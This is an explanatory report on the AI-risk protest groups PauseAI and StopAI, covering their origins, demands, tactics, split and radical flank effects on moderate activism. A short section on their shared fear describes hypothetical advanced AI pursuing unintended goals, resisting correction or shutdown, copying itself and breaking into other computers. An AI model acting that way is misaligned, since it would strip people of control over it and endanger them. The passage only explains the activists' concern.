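# PauseAI and StopAI: does a radical group help or harm moderate AI activism?

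## Who are PauseAI and StopAI, and what is a radical flank effect?

PauseAI and StopAI are activist groups that want governments to halt the race to build AI more capable than people. PauseAI, founded in 2023, asks for a temporary halt under an international treaty and keeps its protests within the law. Two former PauseAI members started StopAI in 2024. It wants a permanent ban, and its members have blocked the doors of an AI company in protest. Many others who worry about advanced AI ask for much less than either group. They want laws that let development continue but require measures such as testing, transparency and incident reporting. The effect that a radical group like StopAI has on more moderate groups in the same movement is called the radical flank effect, and sociologists have argued about it for decades.

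### The two groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. He put his job on hold to do it, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, and began with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The idea came from a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, called on AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The institute has since become PauseAI's largest single funder, as Goldman reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

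PauseAI Global, the international body, now runs a federation of national groups. Meindertsma chairs its board, and its chief executive is Maxime Fournes, who spent about ten years in deep learning and then built the French chapter. The fullest account of its size comes from a mid-2026 funding appeal by da Rui and Fournes, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They counted more than fifteen national groups, thousands of supporters and volunteers, and around two hundred volunteer applications a month, all at a cost of under $600,000 over three years. In the comments, Fournes pointed out that the Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024 alone. He and da Rui wrote that PauseAI Global's money would last until October 2026, and that the executive team needed at least $300,000 a year to keep running. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding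 and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), a roundup of the field from late November, still described grassroots groups as very underfunded.

The size of PauseAI's British chapter depends on what is counted. *One year of PauseAI UK* puts the chapter's core at about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month, plus perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably turn out when asked. PauseAI Global could fund the chapter only to the end of June 2026. That September, after news stories about AI agents hacking companies and warnings of human extinction, tens of thousands of people signed up to its campaign within days, according to Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. The chapter marched through London on the weekend of 21 November. Estimates of the crowd ranged from hundreds (Anadolu, *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*) to about a thousand (Ciudad CCS, *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir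 una pausa a la IA*). Turnout is probably the better measure of the chapter's strength, and it was well above the 100 regulars but far below the number of sign-ups.

PauseAI US is a separate organisation from PauseAI Global. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on animal welfare, founded and leads it. In mid-2026 it had three employees. It lobbies directly and organises volunteers to meet members of Congress and their staff. Outsiders can easily miss the separation because PauseAI Global's website lists Elmore among the heads of its national chapters. However, da Rui and Fournes open their appeal by noting that PauseAI US is a distinct entity with different leaders and a different approach.

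StopAI co-founders Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and bonded over civil resistance, which PauseAI does not allow, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* says StopAI grew out of a "No AGI" hashtag, referring to artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The group is based in Oakland, California, according to Wikipedia's article *Stop AI*. A Stop AI press release (2025) lists Derek Allen as a third co-founder. Neither Kirchner nor Reichstadter is still in the group. UnHerd reports that Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, whereas StopAI's current leaders say the group removed both men that year. In April 2026, Goldman found that StopAI had five co-leaders, including Valerie Sizemore.

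Neither Goldman nor Transformer gives a membership figure or budget for StopAI, so its size has to be judged from its actions, which have been small. Police arrested three people when the group blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in February 2025. The group planned to rely on small numbers from the start. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a co-organiser argued in October 2024 that a few people could halt the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. StopAI's strategy depends on people willing to go to jail, a handful of whom can make national news, while PauseAI's depends on crowds, or at least on enough voters to matter to a politician.

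### The fear they share

Both groups worry that people could lose control of AI. Companies are training more capable systems every year, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a system much more capable than its makers will do what they intend. Such a system might pursue a goal its makers never meant to give it, and might resist correction or shutdown because either would get in the way of that goal. If it could also out-plan people, copy itself and break into other computers, its makers might be unable to regain control. Huge numbers of people could die, possibly everyone, or people could live on with no real say over their future.

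PauseAI's *FAQ* does not claim that existing chatbots will do this. The relevant entry, written around the time of OpenAI's GPT-4, says that companies will cross a dangerous threshold at some point if they keep building more powerful systems. AI safety researchers' estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome range from 2% to 97%, with an average of 30%, according to the FAQ. Among AI researchers in general, the mean is about 14% and the median 5%. The FAQ says selection bias may raise the safety researchers' figures and lower those of AI researchers in general. By September 2026 Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, was telling Foot that a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade was "somewhat optimistic" without a pause.

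StopAI describes the same danger more bluntly. Reichstadter told UnHerd that AI systems could become powerful enough, "even without consciousness, to control the world". The group's July 2025 press release carried the slogan "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!"

PauseAI and StopAI agree, or nearly agree, about the danger of AI, which makes it harder to tell how StopAI affects PauseAI's reputation. Someone who finds talk of extinction absurd might call PauseAI extremist even if StopAI didn't exist.

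### Radical flanks

The term "radical flank effect" comes from the sociologist Herbert Haines, who in the 1980s studied the American civil rights movement. A movement's radical flank is the part whose demands or methods are more extreme than the rest. The effect is positive when moderates gain support, access or concessions because a radical group exists, and negative when they lose support, access or credibility for the same reason. Haines tracked outside donations to civil rights groups from 1957 to 1970 and found that the income of moderate organisations rose as the radicals became more prominent, which suggested that white donors had started to fund the version of the movement they could accept. Many observers of the 1960s had assumed that Black militancy and urban riots would instead provoke a white backlash and harm moderate organisations.

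In this sense, a group is "radical" only relative to others, so it can come to look more or less radical without changing its views. Martin Luther King's campaigns of civil disobedience (open, nonviolent lawbreaking with acceptance of arrest) looked extreme beside the courtroom work of the older civil rights organisations, then moderate once Black Power arrived. Similarly, PauseAI is moderate compared with StopAI but radical compared with someone who wants mandatory safety tests. PauseAI US in effect claims to be a useful radical flank for others when it tells donors that it makes bold policy more possible by shifting the Overton window, the range of policies that people regard as acceptable. StopAI could therefore make ordinary safety regulation look sensible without helping PauseAI, or even while damaging it.

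Researchers propose two main processes behind these effects. The first is contrast, in which a moderate group looks more reasonable when people see it beside a radical one. A legislator who has only heard of mandatory testing may think a treaty to pause AI training is outlandish. If the legislator then learns of a group that wants a permanent ban and chains doors shut, the treaty becomes the middle option. This works only if the legislator knows about both groups and can tell them apart.

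Taint by association works on people who don't tell the groups apart. The public or officials blame the whole movement for what one part of it does, including moderates who opposed a blockade. The similar names add to the confusion. A newspaper reader who half-remembers "one of those AI groups" outside OpenAI's office could easily blame the wrong one. A commenter below da Rui and Fournes's appeal made the same argument about PauseAI Global and PauseAI US, saying that credit and blame will pass between them regardless of the legal paperwork, and that only a change of name, not a disclaimer, will stop it. The names "PauseAI" and "StopAI" are only slightly easier to tell apart.

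PauseAI's strategists seem to believe in both processes. Da Rui and Fournes list radical activists who stretch the Overton window among the niches that a healthy movement needs. In the same document, they name "violence association" as one way their own movement could fail, with violent or illegal factions attaching themselves to PauseAI and destroying its legitimacy. They rate that damage as reversible if PauseAI acts fast and catastrophic if it doesn't, and they promise to publicly disown any actor who advocates violence. A group can coherently want to benefit from the contrast with radicals while fearing being associated with them, and the obvious way to get the benefit without the association is to distance itself from them publicly.

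### Five audiences

Contrast and taint can run at the same time because different people are watching, and they know different amounts about AI activism.

- **The public.** Most people know little about either group, so they have little to contrast. What matters here is support for a pause or for regulation, and also identification, meaning how far a person feels that a group is made up of people like them.
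- **Lawmakers.** They have more reason to learn who is who, and more to lose from bad company. Da Rui and Fournes recount that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI at its Brussels conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. Eight members of that parliament attended, and the German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. Access of this kind is what PauseAI could gain through contrast or lose through taint.
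- **AI companies.** A company with protesters at its door could respond by talking to its politer critics. It could also start to treat every critic as a security problem.
- **Journalists.** They count twice, since they form a view of their own and then supply most of what the public and many lawmakers know. Transformer's guide separated the groups with some care, yet PauseAI supporters still complained in the comments that its title made them out to be "anti-AI", and Transformer amended the article to make clear that not all the groups oppose all forms of AI. Goldman's article put both names in one headline, after an attack whose suspect both groups say was never a member.
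- **The movement's own recruits.** StopAI may draw off people who would otherwise have given their time to PauseAI. Some of those would have wanted to break the law, and PauseAI may be better off without them. Others may never join anything, because the most visible activists look like people they would not want their colleagues to see them with. Da Rui and Fournes try to keep PauseAI "mainstream-coded" for roughly this reason.

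### What "helps" and "harms" have to mean

The question of whether StopAI helps or harms moderate AI activism is too vague to answer as it stands. A usable claim has to specify who gains or loses (PauseAI Global, PauseAI US, or advocates of ordinary safety regulation) and with which of the five audiences. It also has to compare the result with what would have happened if StopAI had never existed. For example, one could claim that StopAI's blockades made congressional offices more willing to meet PauseAI US than they would otherwise have been. One could also claim that the same blockades put off ordinary Americans who might have joined PauseAI US. Both claims could be true, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out or a single verdict to cover both.

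PauseAI has grown while StopAI has been active, but it is hard to tell whether StopAI contributed. In 2025, in *A new phase for PauseAI*, PauseAI announced its grant from the Future of Life Institute and reported more than 600 members and chapters in 13 countries. StopAI had by then been blocking doors for months, so the grant could be a positive flank effect like the one Haines found among donors. But the institute wrote the letter that inspired PauseAI, and it might well have funded the group even if Kirchner and Reichstadter had not been protesting. For the surge in sign-ups in September 2026, the news of that fortnight is an even more obvious alternative explanation.

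Without StopAI, its founders might have carried out radical protests under another name, or someone else might have. The founders wanted to break the law for this cause before they had an organisation, and Reichstadter had a long record of civil disobedience over abortion rights. If a substitute would have appeared, StopAI's own effect is only the difference between what it did and what the substitute would have done. That difference could be quite small even if radical protest as a whole has a large effect.

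## How far apart are their demands?

PauseAI and StopAI want to halt almost the same training runs immediately, but they disagree about whether anyone should ever restart them and what should happen to the AI that people already use.

### PauseAI's temporary pause

In its *PauseAI Proposal*, PauseAI (2025) asks governments to stop the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and under democratic control. The word "general" leaves out narrow tools, such as software that looks for cancer in scans. A general system falls under the pause if it meets any one of three tests:

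- It has more than 10¹² parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.
- Its training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.
- Its makers expect it to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic and professional subjects.

The compute and exam limits roughly match the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 and are now outdated. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, scored above 88% on MMLU with about a third of the compute limit, so a model can now exceed the exam limit while staying under the compute limit. PauseAI's FAQ promises that almost all existing AI would stay legal, which is true if one counts every spam filter and image classifier. Today's chatbots would also stay legal in the sense that PauseAI does not ask anyone to delete them, but their makers could not train successors.

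A treaty would enforce all this. An international agency like the one that inspects nuclear programmes would approve large training runs and, after outside testing, the release of models. Inspectors could look for secret runs by tracking chips, monitoring energy use, visiting data centres and encouraging whistleblowers. An earlier version of the proposal, from PauseAI (2024), required every UN member state to sign. The 2025 version drops that requirement, adds the word "temporary", and asks for a fast process that no single country can veto, with the United States and China both taking part.

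But the pause has no end date. Training could resume only if developers could guarantee safety, and PauseAI accepts that they may never be able to, in which case "we should never allow training of such systems". A common objection is that researchers need to build advanced AI to learn how to make it safe. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* responds by proposing a way to approve certain training runs during the pause. PauseAI would also hold back improvements in computer hardware, since otherwise AI development might advance suddenly when the pause ended. Its longer-term ideas include limits on publishing new training algorithms, which would affect university research and are a large demand for the more moderate of the two groups.

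PauseAI's documents conflict on whether one country should pause alone. In its 2025 proposal, PauseAI calls on individual countries, especially the United States, to act "right now". In their 2026 appeal, da Rui and Fournes describe the demand as a binding international treaty, "never a unilateral pause". The newer text probably reflects PauseAI Global's current position. Da Rui and Fournes also say they would give up the pause for a better instrument, though they think a movement needs a single clear demand to rally around. PauseAI US seeks a global treaty and also campaigns for ordinary federal and state safeguards on frontier AI.

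### StopAI's permanent ban

StopAI wants governments to ban AGI permanently. The undated Stop AI proposal mentions OpenAI's o3 model, so it dates from December 2024 or later. It calls on governments to shut down all work on general-purpose models, destroy the existing ones and disband the companies that work only on such models. StopAI counts any model at least as capable as GPT-4 as general-purpose. Governments would start by destroying every neural network trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, the same threshold at which PauseAI would stop new training.

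StopAI then wants a limit ten trillion times lower, at 10¹² FLOPs, for anything that uses a neural network, because better algorithms will let developers do more with less computation. A modern graphics card performs that many operations in a fraction of a second, and AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, needed several hundred thousand times as many. Taken literally, the limit would outlaw nearly every useful neural network, including the medical tools that PauseAI exempts. The number may be a mistake, because StopAI compares it to the 80 teraFLOPS of IBM's Watson computer, which is a speed in operations per second, while a training limit is a total number of operations. Still, StopAI accepts that enforcing the limit quickly could cause "infrastructure collapse", which it prefers to extinction.

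StopAI answers "Not necessarily" when asked whether it wants to ban all AI. Small tools for a single field could remain, unless most professionals in that field voted against using them to protect their jobs. But StopAI would ban generative AI and all the images, video, audio and text made with it, and destroy any such content that already exists. PauseAI says in its statement of values that it wants no "purity spirals" about being against AI. It also says there that it uses AI models to translate its website, and StopAI's proposal would require those translations to be removed.

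The two groups disagree most deeply over evidence. StopAI argues that no experiment could show that a superhuman system will stay safe forever, so there is no evidence to wait for. It wants a new federal AI agency to employ only people who believe that controlling such a system is impossible. PauseAI thinks control *may* be impossible, and would let its proposed regulator find out whether it is.

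StopAI has not softened its proposed ban since. In its July 2025 press release, it demanded that governments permanently ban AGI and shut down OpenAI. Morgan (2026), writing in UnHerd, described the goal as a permanent and binding international ban on AGI and superintelligence. The international scope matters because StopAI had proposed stopping the American companies first and then helping people in China and Russia resist their own governments.

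### StopAI's claims about extinction

StopAI's estimate of the danger has changed a great deal. When the group announced its first blockade in October 2024, it put the chance that AGI would cause human extinction above 99%. A co-organiser defended the figure online, but rejected the press release's suggestion that AGI might arrive that year. He argued about the very long run, saying that nobody can test a machine that does not exist yet or model all its effects on the world, and that complex systems eventually fail. He also argued that machines able to maintain and copy themselves would undergo a kind of natural selection. The variants that lasted would be those that shaped their surroundings to suit hardware, which can tolerate temperatures and chemicals that kill people.

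One critic replied that people in a semiconductor factory notice and correct errors before they pile up and kill everyone inside. The co-organiser answered that a factory needs to keep its workers alive, whereas self-sufficient machines would not. That is a fair reply, but it removes only one safeguard, and to get to 99% he would have to show that all the others fail too. Another reader pointed out a problem for the wider movement: even StopAI's natural supporters in PauseAI would have to say that they broadly agreed but did not think extinction was certain.

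By July 2025 StopAI was citing a 19% chance instead, from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. That is close to the 14% mean in PauseAI's FAQ and the one in six that PauseAI US cites. A 19% risk is a good reason for a long pause, but it did little to support StopAI's demand for a permanent ban. That demand still rested on the claim that nobody can ever prove safety, which StopAI repeated in the press release that cited the 19% figure.

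StopAI broadened its message beyond extinction after members elected Matthew Hall as leader in autumn 2025, Morgan reported. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of its organisers, told her that the group now also stressed autonomous weapons, surveillance, resource use and job losses, and said, "we don't want the message to be all doom". StopAI's written proposal already covered surveillance, deepfakes and jobs, so the change was mainly in emphasis.

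### A scale of demands

Proposals to control AI can be ranked by how much development would have to stop and how hard it would be to restart. Voluntary standards rank lowest. In September 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams noted that companies would not have to follow them.

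Transparency and testing laws in the EU, California and New York impose duties on developers but let development continue, with no cap on how capable a model may become. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to evaluate the model and report serious incidents. At the same threshold, PauseAI's treaty would halt development and StopAI's ban would require the model to be destroyed. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, takes a similar approach.

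A voluntary delay stops some work, but only briefly. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said he would extend the delay if safety progress fell short, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic decides how much progress is enough and judges whether it has made it. Nearly three months earlier, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office had complained in a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all promised to stop or pause if their safeguards fell behind, but that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise.

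Amodei's proposals for legislation go further than his company's delay. He called for mandatory outside testing and for blocking the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a similar proposal from March 2025, a treaty under which national AI safety institutes would audit models and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Both plans let development continue unless someone finds a problem, whereas PauseAI wants it stopped until someone shows it is safe.

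In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, organised a call to prohibit superintelligence. The signatories, who included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, wanted the ban to last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, as Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. They also required "strong public buy-in", according to the Marketing AI Institute. Those conditions closely resemble PauseAI's. The main difference is that the statement covers a kind of AI nobody had yet built, while PauseAI's thresholds cover models companies were already training. This may help explain why a moratorium on superintelligence can attract a broad coalition. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published alongside the statement, 64% of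 Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe, according to its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

PauseAI and StopAI were far apart on this scale until September 2026. Then Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His bill with Representative Greg Casar combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause on advanced AI. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that merely *match* human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Most people would call that AGI, so the ban would cover much of what StopAI wants to forbid. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence,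 and offenders could face 20 years in prison.

The bill's pause is easier to lift than PauseAI's, though. It would end once the agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models, even if no one had solved the underlying safety problem. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress but reported that several employees of AI companies had endorsed it. PauseAI's own demand had also become less unusual by then. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) placed the bill in the context of calls from industry and government for a pause.

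| Proposal | What would stop | What would let it restart |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | Nothing | Not applicable |
| EU AI Act, SB 53, RAISE Act | Nothing, if developers meet their duties | Not applicable |
| Anthropic's November 2026 delay | Early training of one company's next model | The company's own judgment, after at least six weeks |
| Amodei's proposed law; 2025 treaty proposal | Models whose risks outrun their safeguards | Better safeguards |
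| October 2025 statement | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| PauseAI | New training of general models above about GPT-4's level | A guarantee of safety, and democratic control |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence for good; other advanced AI for now | For the pause only, a working regulator with rules |
| StopAI | All general-purpose AI at GPT-4's level or above, including existing models | Nothing |

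### Demands and methods

Campaigners close together on this scale can use different tactics. Sanders and Casar are pursuing a permanent ban by introducing a bill, while StopAI blocks doors to demand one. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, but its demand is much closer to StopAI's than to SB 53.

| | Lawful methods | Civil disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| **Development continues under rules** | Policy groups that support testing and transparency laws | No prominent group |
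| **Frontier development stops** | PauseAI Global, PauseAI US, Sanders and Casar | StopAI |

PauseAI is moderate compared with StopAI but radical compared with groups that accept continued development, so there are two radical-flank questions. The first is whether StopAI makes PauseAI look reasonable or disreputable. The most visible difference between these two groups is in their methods. The second is whether people who call for a halt, lawfully or not, help or hurt those who only want safety tests. PauseAI could affect the people who only want tests through its demand alone, even if StopAI's blockades had never happened.

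No prominent AI protest has used radical methods to press a mild demand, such as incident reporting. This makes it hard to tell whether people who react badly to StopAI are reacting to its blockades, its demand for a ban or both. Researchers studying other movements can vary demands and methods separately.

An outsider may also see no difference between PauseAI's demand and StopAI's. PauseAI's FAQ calls what it wants a "ban" and then gives the conditions. The pause has no end date and would lift only once safety is guaranteed, so someone who doubts scientists can ever guarantee it will reasonably treat the pause as permanent. The distinction matters even less to an AI company, because its investors cannot wait indefinitely. Amodei, who knows the debate well, dismissed both ideas together, writing that "stopping or pausing AI development" was infeasible and undesirable. Axios placed Sanders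 among the "doomers", a label that covers supporters of either a pause or a ban.

Ordinary people would most notice the difference in what happens to existing AI. PauseAI's plan would let them keep using the chatbots they have, while StopAI would destroy those chatbots and everything they have ever written. A voter who knew that might well find PauseAI moderate by comparison, but StopAI's demand is in a long policy document, while the banners outside OpenAI are about everyone dying.

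## Why did StopAI break from PauseAI, and how does each speak of the other?

PauseAI US says StopAI exists because its founders wanted to break the law and PauseAI would not let them. The founders talked more about wanting to ban AGI forever. Both explanations can be true, but the order of events suggests that the dispute over lawbreaking ended their cooperation.

### From a joint protest to a split

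On 12 February 2024, dozens of people protested outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco as its employees left work. PauseAI (2024) had advertised the event as a joint protest with No AGI, the name Sam Kirchner used for his protests and social media accounts before StopAI existed. The event page listed Kirchner as a co-organiser and gave him and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US as contacts. The protesters wanted OpenAI to stop working towards AGI and to drop the Pentagon as a client. A month earlier, the company had deleted a ban on military uses from its usage policy.

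The two organisers already had different aims. In VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*, Elmore asked for "a global, indefinite pause on frontier development of AGI until it's safe". Kirchner said that "we really shouldn't be building AGI in the first place", and that researchers should look at whole brain emulation (copying a human brain in software) instead. He argued that people get much of their sense of purpose from work and would lose it if AGI did everything for them, which he called the psychological threat.

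Kirchner worried that AGI could take away the work that gives people's lives meaning, which helps explain why a pause was not enough for him. Someone who fears only extinction could accept AGI once scientists had made it safe, but a safe AGI could still take away that work.

Later that year Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded StopAI. In November 2025, after the threat against OpenAI staff described in WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, PauseAI US gave its account of the break. It said the two men had wanted to chain themselves to OpenAI's doors and obstruct people leaving the building, and that PauseAI's leaders had refused to allow it. Elmore told Goldman in April 2026, "I kicked them out."

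PauseAI Global gives a different account. In November 2025 it added a note to the old event page, stating that Kirchner had attended only as a representative of No AGI and had "never been a member, volunteer, or leader within PauseAI". That is hard to reconcile with Elmore having kicked him out. Perhaps she barred him from PauseAI US's events and channels although he had never formally joined. Anyone can join PauseAI's public Discord server, so someone could spend a long time around the group without signing anything. The note doesn't mention Reichstadter. PauseAI had an obvious reason by then to distance itself from Kirchner, and the note makes the relationship sound more distant than it was, since the page above it still names him as a co-organiser.

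Reichstadter described the difference between the groups in *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, a September 2025 interview he gave while fasting outside Anthropic's headquarters. He said StopAI was founded on the principle that superintelligence is "inherently too dangerous of a technology ever to be built", whereas PauseAI would allow it once it could be built safely. He had reportedly left StopAI the month before, so he was speaking as a founder rather than for the group. An earlier podcast episode, Consistently Candid's *Should we be engaging in civil disobedience to protest AGI development?*, also covers why StopAI wanted a stop "and not just a pause", according to its notes.

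Neither side is neutral. PauseAI US and Elmore were speaking after threats and an attack, when it helped them to be seen as having refused to break the law. Reichstadter was trying to win people over, which gave him a reason to describe the split as a matter of principle rather than an expulsion. But Elmore and Kirchner already disagreed about a permanent ban in February 2024 and still organised a protest together, whereas PauseAI would not accept the blockades.

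StopAI could not have carried out even a mild version of its plan under PauseAI's rules, because every stage depended on getting arrested. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, co-organiser Remmelt Ellen explained that protesters would sit in front of the company's gate until police arrested them, and would keep returning after each release until a court held them in custody. At trial they would plead necessity, a defence for crimes committed in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. If they won, they hoped to be free to keep blocking AI companies' offices. Ellen acknowledged that climate activists had tried the same defence with mixed results.

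Some activists find PauseAI too tame for reasons unrelated to the law. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices in September 2025. He told Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that a small, brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him. He said activists put pressure on a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying", which PauseAI could do without breaking any law.

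### PauseAI's rules

Volunteers for PauseAI US have to sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. PauseAI's international website also asks volunteers to sign an agreement, even if they only want to work on the site. Elmore told Goldman that the group vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging so that people do not associate it with extreme views. An agreement also gives PauseAI US clear grounds for removing anyone else who wants to blockade a door.

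Protesters then accept eight pledges in PauseAI's code of conduct. The nonviolence pledge rules out verbal aggression and provoking others, on the grounds that "Violence is the quickest way to undermine our message". Protesters promise to obey the law and follow police instructions that don't conflict with their rights or safety. They also promise to treat police and bystanders with respect, welcome people from different backgrounds, and report hazards or threatening behaviour.

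Other pledges protect PauseAI's reputation more directly. Protesters agree to avoid doing or saying anything that could damage the movement's standing, and to report anyone who breaks the code. This is close to a rule against letting one protester's conduct discredit the rest. Under the heading "Action over doom", they also promise to talk about solutions, a pledge that fits poorly with chants that everyone is going to die. PauseAI thinks a hopeful atmosphere will attract more people.

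PauseAI US takes further precautions on the day of a protest. Its organisers consult the authorities and the building's security staff. They also check every sign and turn away any with blood on it, or with wording that someone could mistake for a threat, even if the author meant it as a joke or a figure of speech. This guards against a single alarming photograph. One volunteer keeps the pavement clear, which removes an easy reason for police to step in.

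PauseAI has a separate code for all its events and online spaces, which bans threats and harassment. Penalties range from a quiet reminder to a permanent ban, and PauseAI can refer serious cases to the authorities. The code covers the public Discord server, but PauseAI vets people later, when they try to become volunteers. The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home in April 2026 had posted on that server, and Elmore said he "didn't get any further in onboarding".

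PauseAI gives moral reasons for some of this restraint. In *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, published after the attack on Altman's home, it called violence morally wrong and said it avoids personal attacks because they are unethical, rather than because they don't work. It defends staying within the law on more practical grounds, arguing that its results show lawful, peaceful campaigning is "the way to go". Evidence that blockades work could therefore give PauseAI a reason to reconsider civil disobedience, though not violence or personal abuse.

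### StopAI's attacks on other safety advocates

StopAI has been much harsher towards other people who worry about AI than towards PauseAI. In February 2025, one of its protesters jumped on stage at the Effective Altruism Global conference, called the speaker, Neil Buddy Shah, a "fucking murderer", and insulted the audience. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, provides much of the funding for AI safety. Shah chairs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, so StopAI saw him as helping to run a company that might kill everyone.

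That April, a protester began shouting at an event where Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was appearing. He was a stranger target because he signed the March 2023 letter that inspired PauseAI and has spent much of his time since then warning about the dangers of AI. Transformer cited this incident and the one at the conference as examples of StopAI's "extremely adversarial approach" to the rest of the field.

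StopAI has also criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky on social media, although he has argued for many years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone and has called for an international halt. When Reichstadter considered why Yudkowsky was not on hunger strike, he said, "People can find many different reasons not to do things." Reichstadter seemed to judge fellow campaigners by what they would risk as much as by what they believed.

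Émile Torres, a prominent critic of AI safety and effective altruism, is one of StopAI's best-known supporters. Torres appeared on the first episode of the group's podcast and posted a photo in a StopAI T-shirt. Torres has called effective altruism "sort of a cult", and warned in 2025 that its members might start talking about using force to prevent AGI, a risk Torres blamed mostly on Yudkowsky's writing. Torres and StopAI probably get on partly because both dislike safety advocates who are close to the AI companies.

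StopAI also recruits in places PauseAI may rarely reach. Kaufmyn met Kirchner and Reichstadter at a protest in support of Palestine. She told Morgan that for her the campaign was about being "anti-establishment" and "anti-fascist". Members of Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for mass civil disobedience, have mentored StopAI. By contrast, Elmore and PauseAI UK's Joseph Miller come from effective altruism and AI safety. Someone like Kaufmyn might never have joined PauseAI, so not every StopAI recruit is a loss to the more moderate group.

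PauseAI also criticises the AI safety establishment. Felix de Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US, told Transformer that some people in AI safety still treat certain AI companies as "good guys" even though all of them are in the same race. Elmore has also grown more critical of the field. Their complaints overlap with StopAI's, but de Simone made his in an email to a reporter and did not accuse anyone of murder.

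Some sympathisers admired StopAI's courage without accepting its claims. When the group announced its first blockade, the reader who warned that its 99% figure would put off PauseAI's members began with "Respect for doing this". Another admired the protesters for risking jail but warned that their necessity defence would fail if they argued it as badly as they had argued their case in the press release. A third said the release made StopAI look like an "easily dismissible crank", and Ellen broadly agreed with that reader's advice. Someone else pointed out that climate groups had also gone further than the science, and that the public seemed to rarely check activists' claims against expert opinion.

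### Could the split be staged?

PauseAI US says it has not worked with StopAI at any time since StopAI was founded, and the available evidence supports this. In some movements, radicals and moderates plan together for the radicals to cause trouble and the moderates to offer the authorities a reasonable way to end it. One defender of StopAI's first blockade made a similar case, writing that moderates get results within boundaries that extremists set, so the two "need to learn how to work together". Da Rui and Fournes, PauseAI Global's strategists, also see a use for radicals.

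Public criticism alone would not prove much, because two groups that were secretly cooperating would also criticise each other. Their less calculated behaviour is more convincing. StopAI insulted a hall full of people whom PauseAI might want as donors or volunteers, which it would have had little reason to do if it had been trying to help PauseAI. Kirchner also presented both groups as ordinary when he could have made PauseAI look moderate by comparison. In a 2024 press release quoted by WIRED, he said that people in AI might find PauseAI radical, but that the general public would not, and would not find a complete stop radical either.

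The hostility between the two groups comes mostly from PauseAI, which has repeatedly disowned StopAI. Reichstadter, by contrast, described PauseAI's position fairly and without insults. StopAI came closest to a jibe in its November 2025 statement about Kirchner, which ended, "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." That may have been a dig at PauseAI's name or just a promise to keep going. One reader was appalled to see it in a message about a man whom OpenAI's staff had reason to fear.

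Because the groups don't coordinate, PauseAI cannot ask StopAI to hold off in a week when volunteers are meeting members of Congress, and StopAI cannot count on PauseAI to follow up with politicians when a blockade makes the news. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that the climate movement's mixture of tactics works because its groups agree on an overall goal. She suggested that AI groups might find one if they met regularly. PauseAI and StopAI both want to halt frontier development now, but PauseAI doesn't want to meet with StopAI.

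Contrast doesn't require a plan, though, only an audience that can tell the groups apart.

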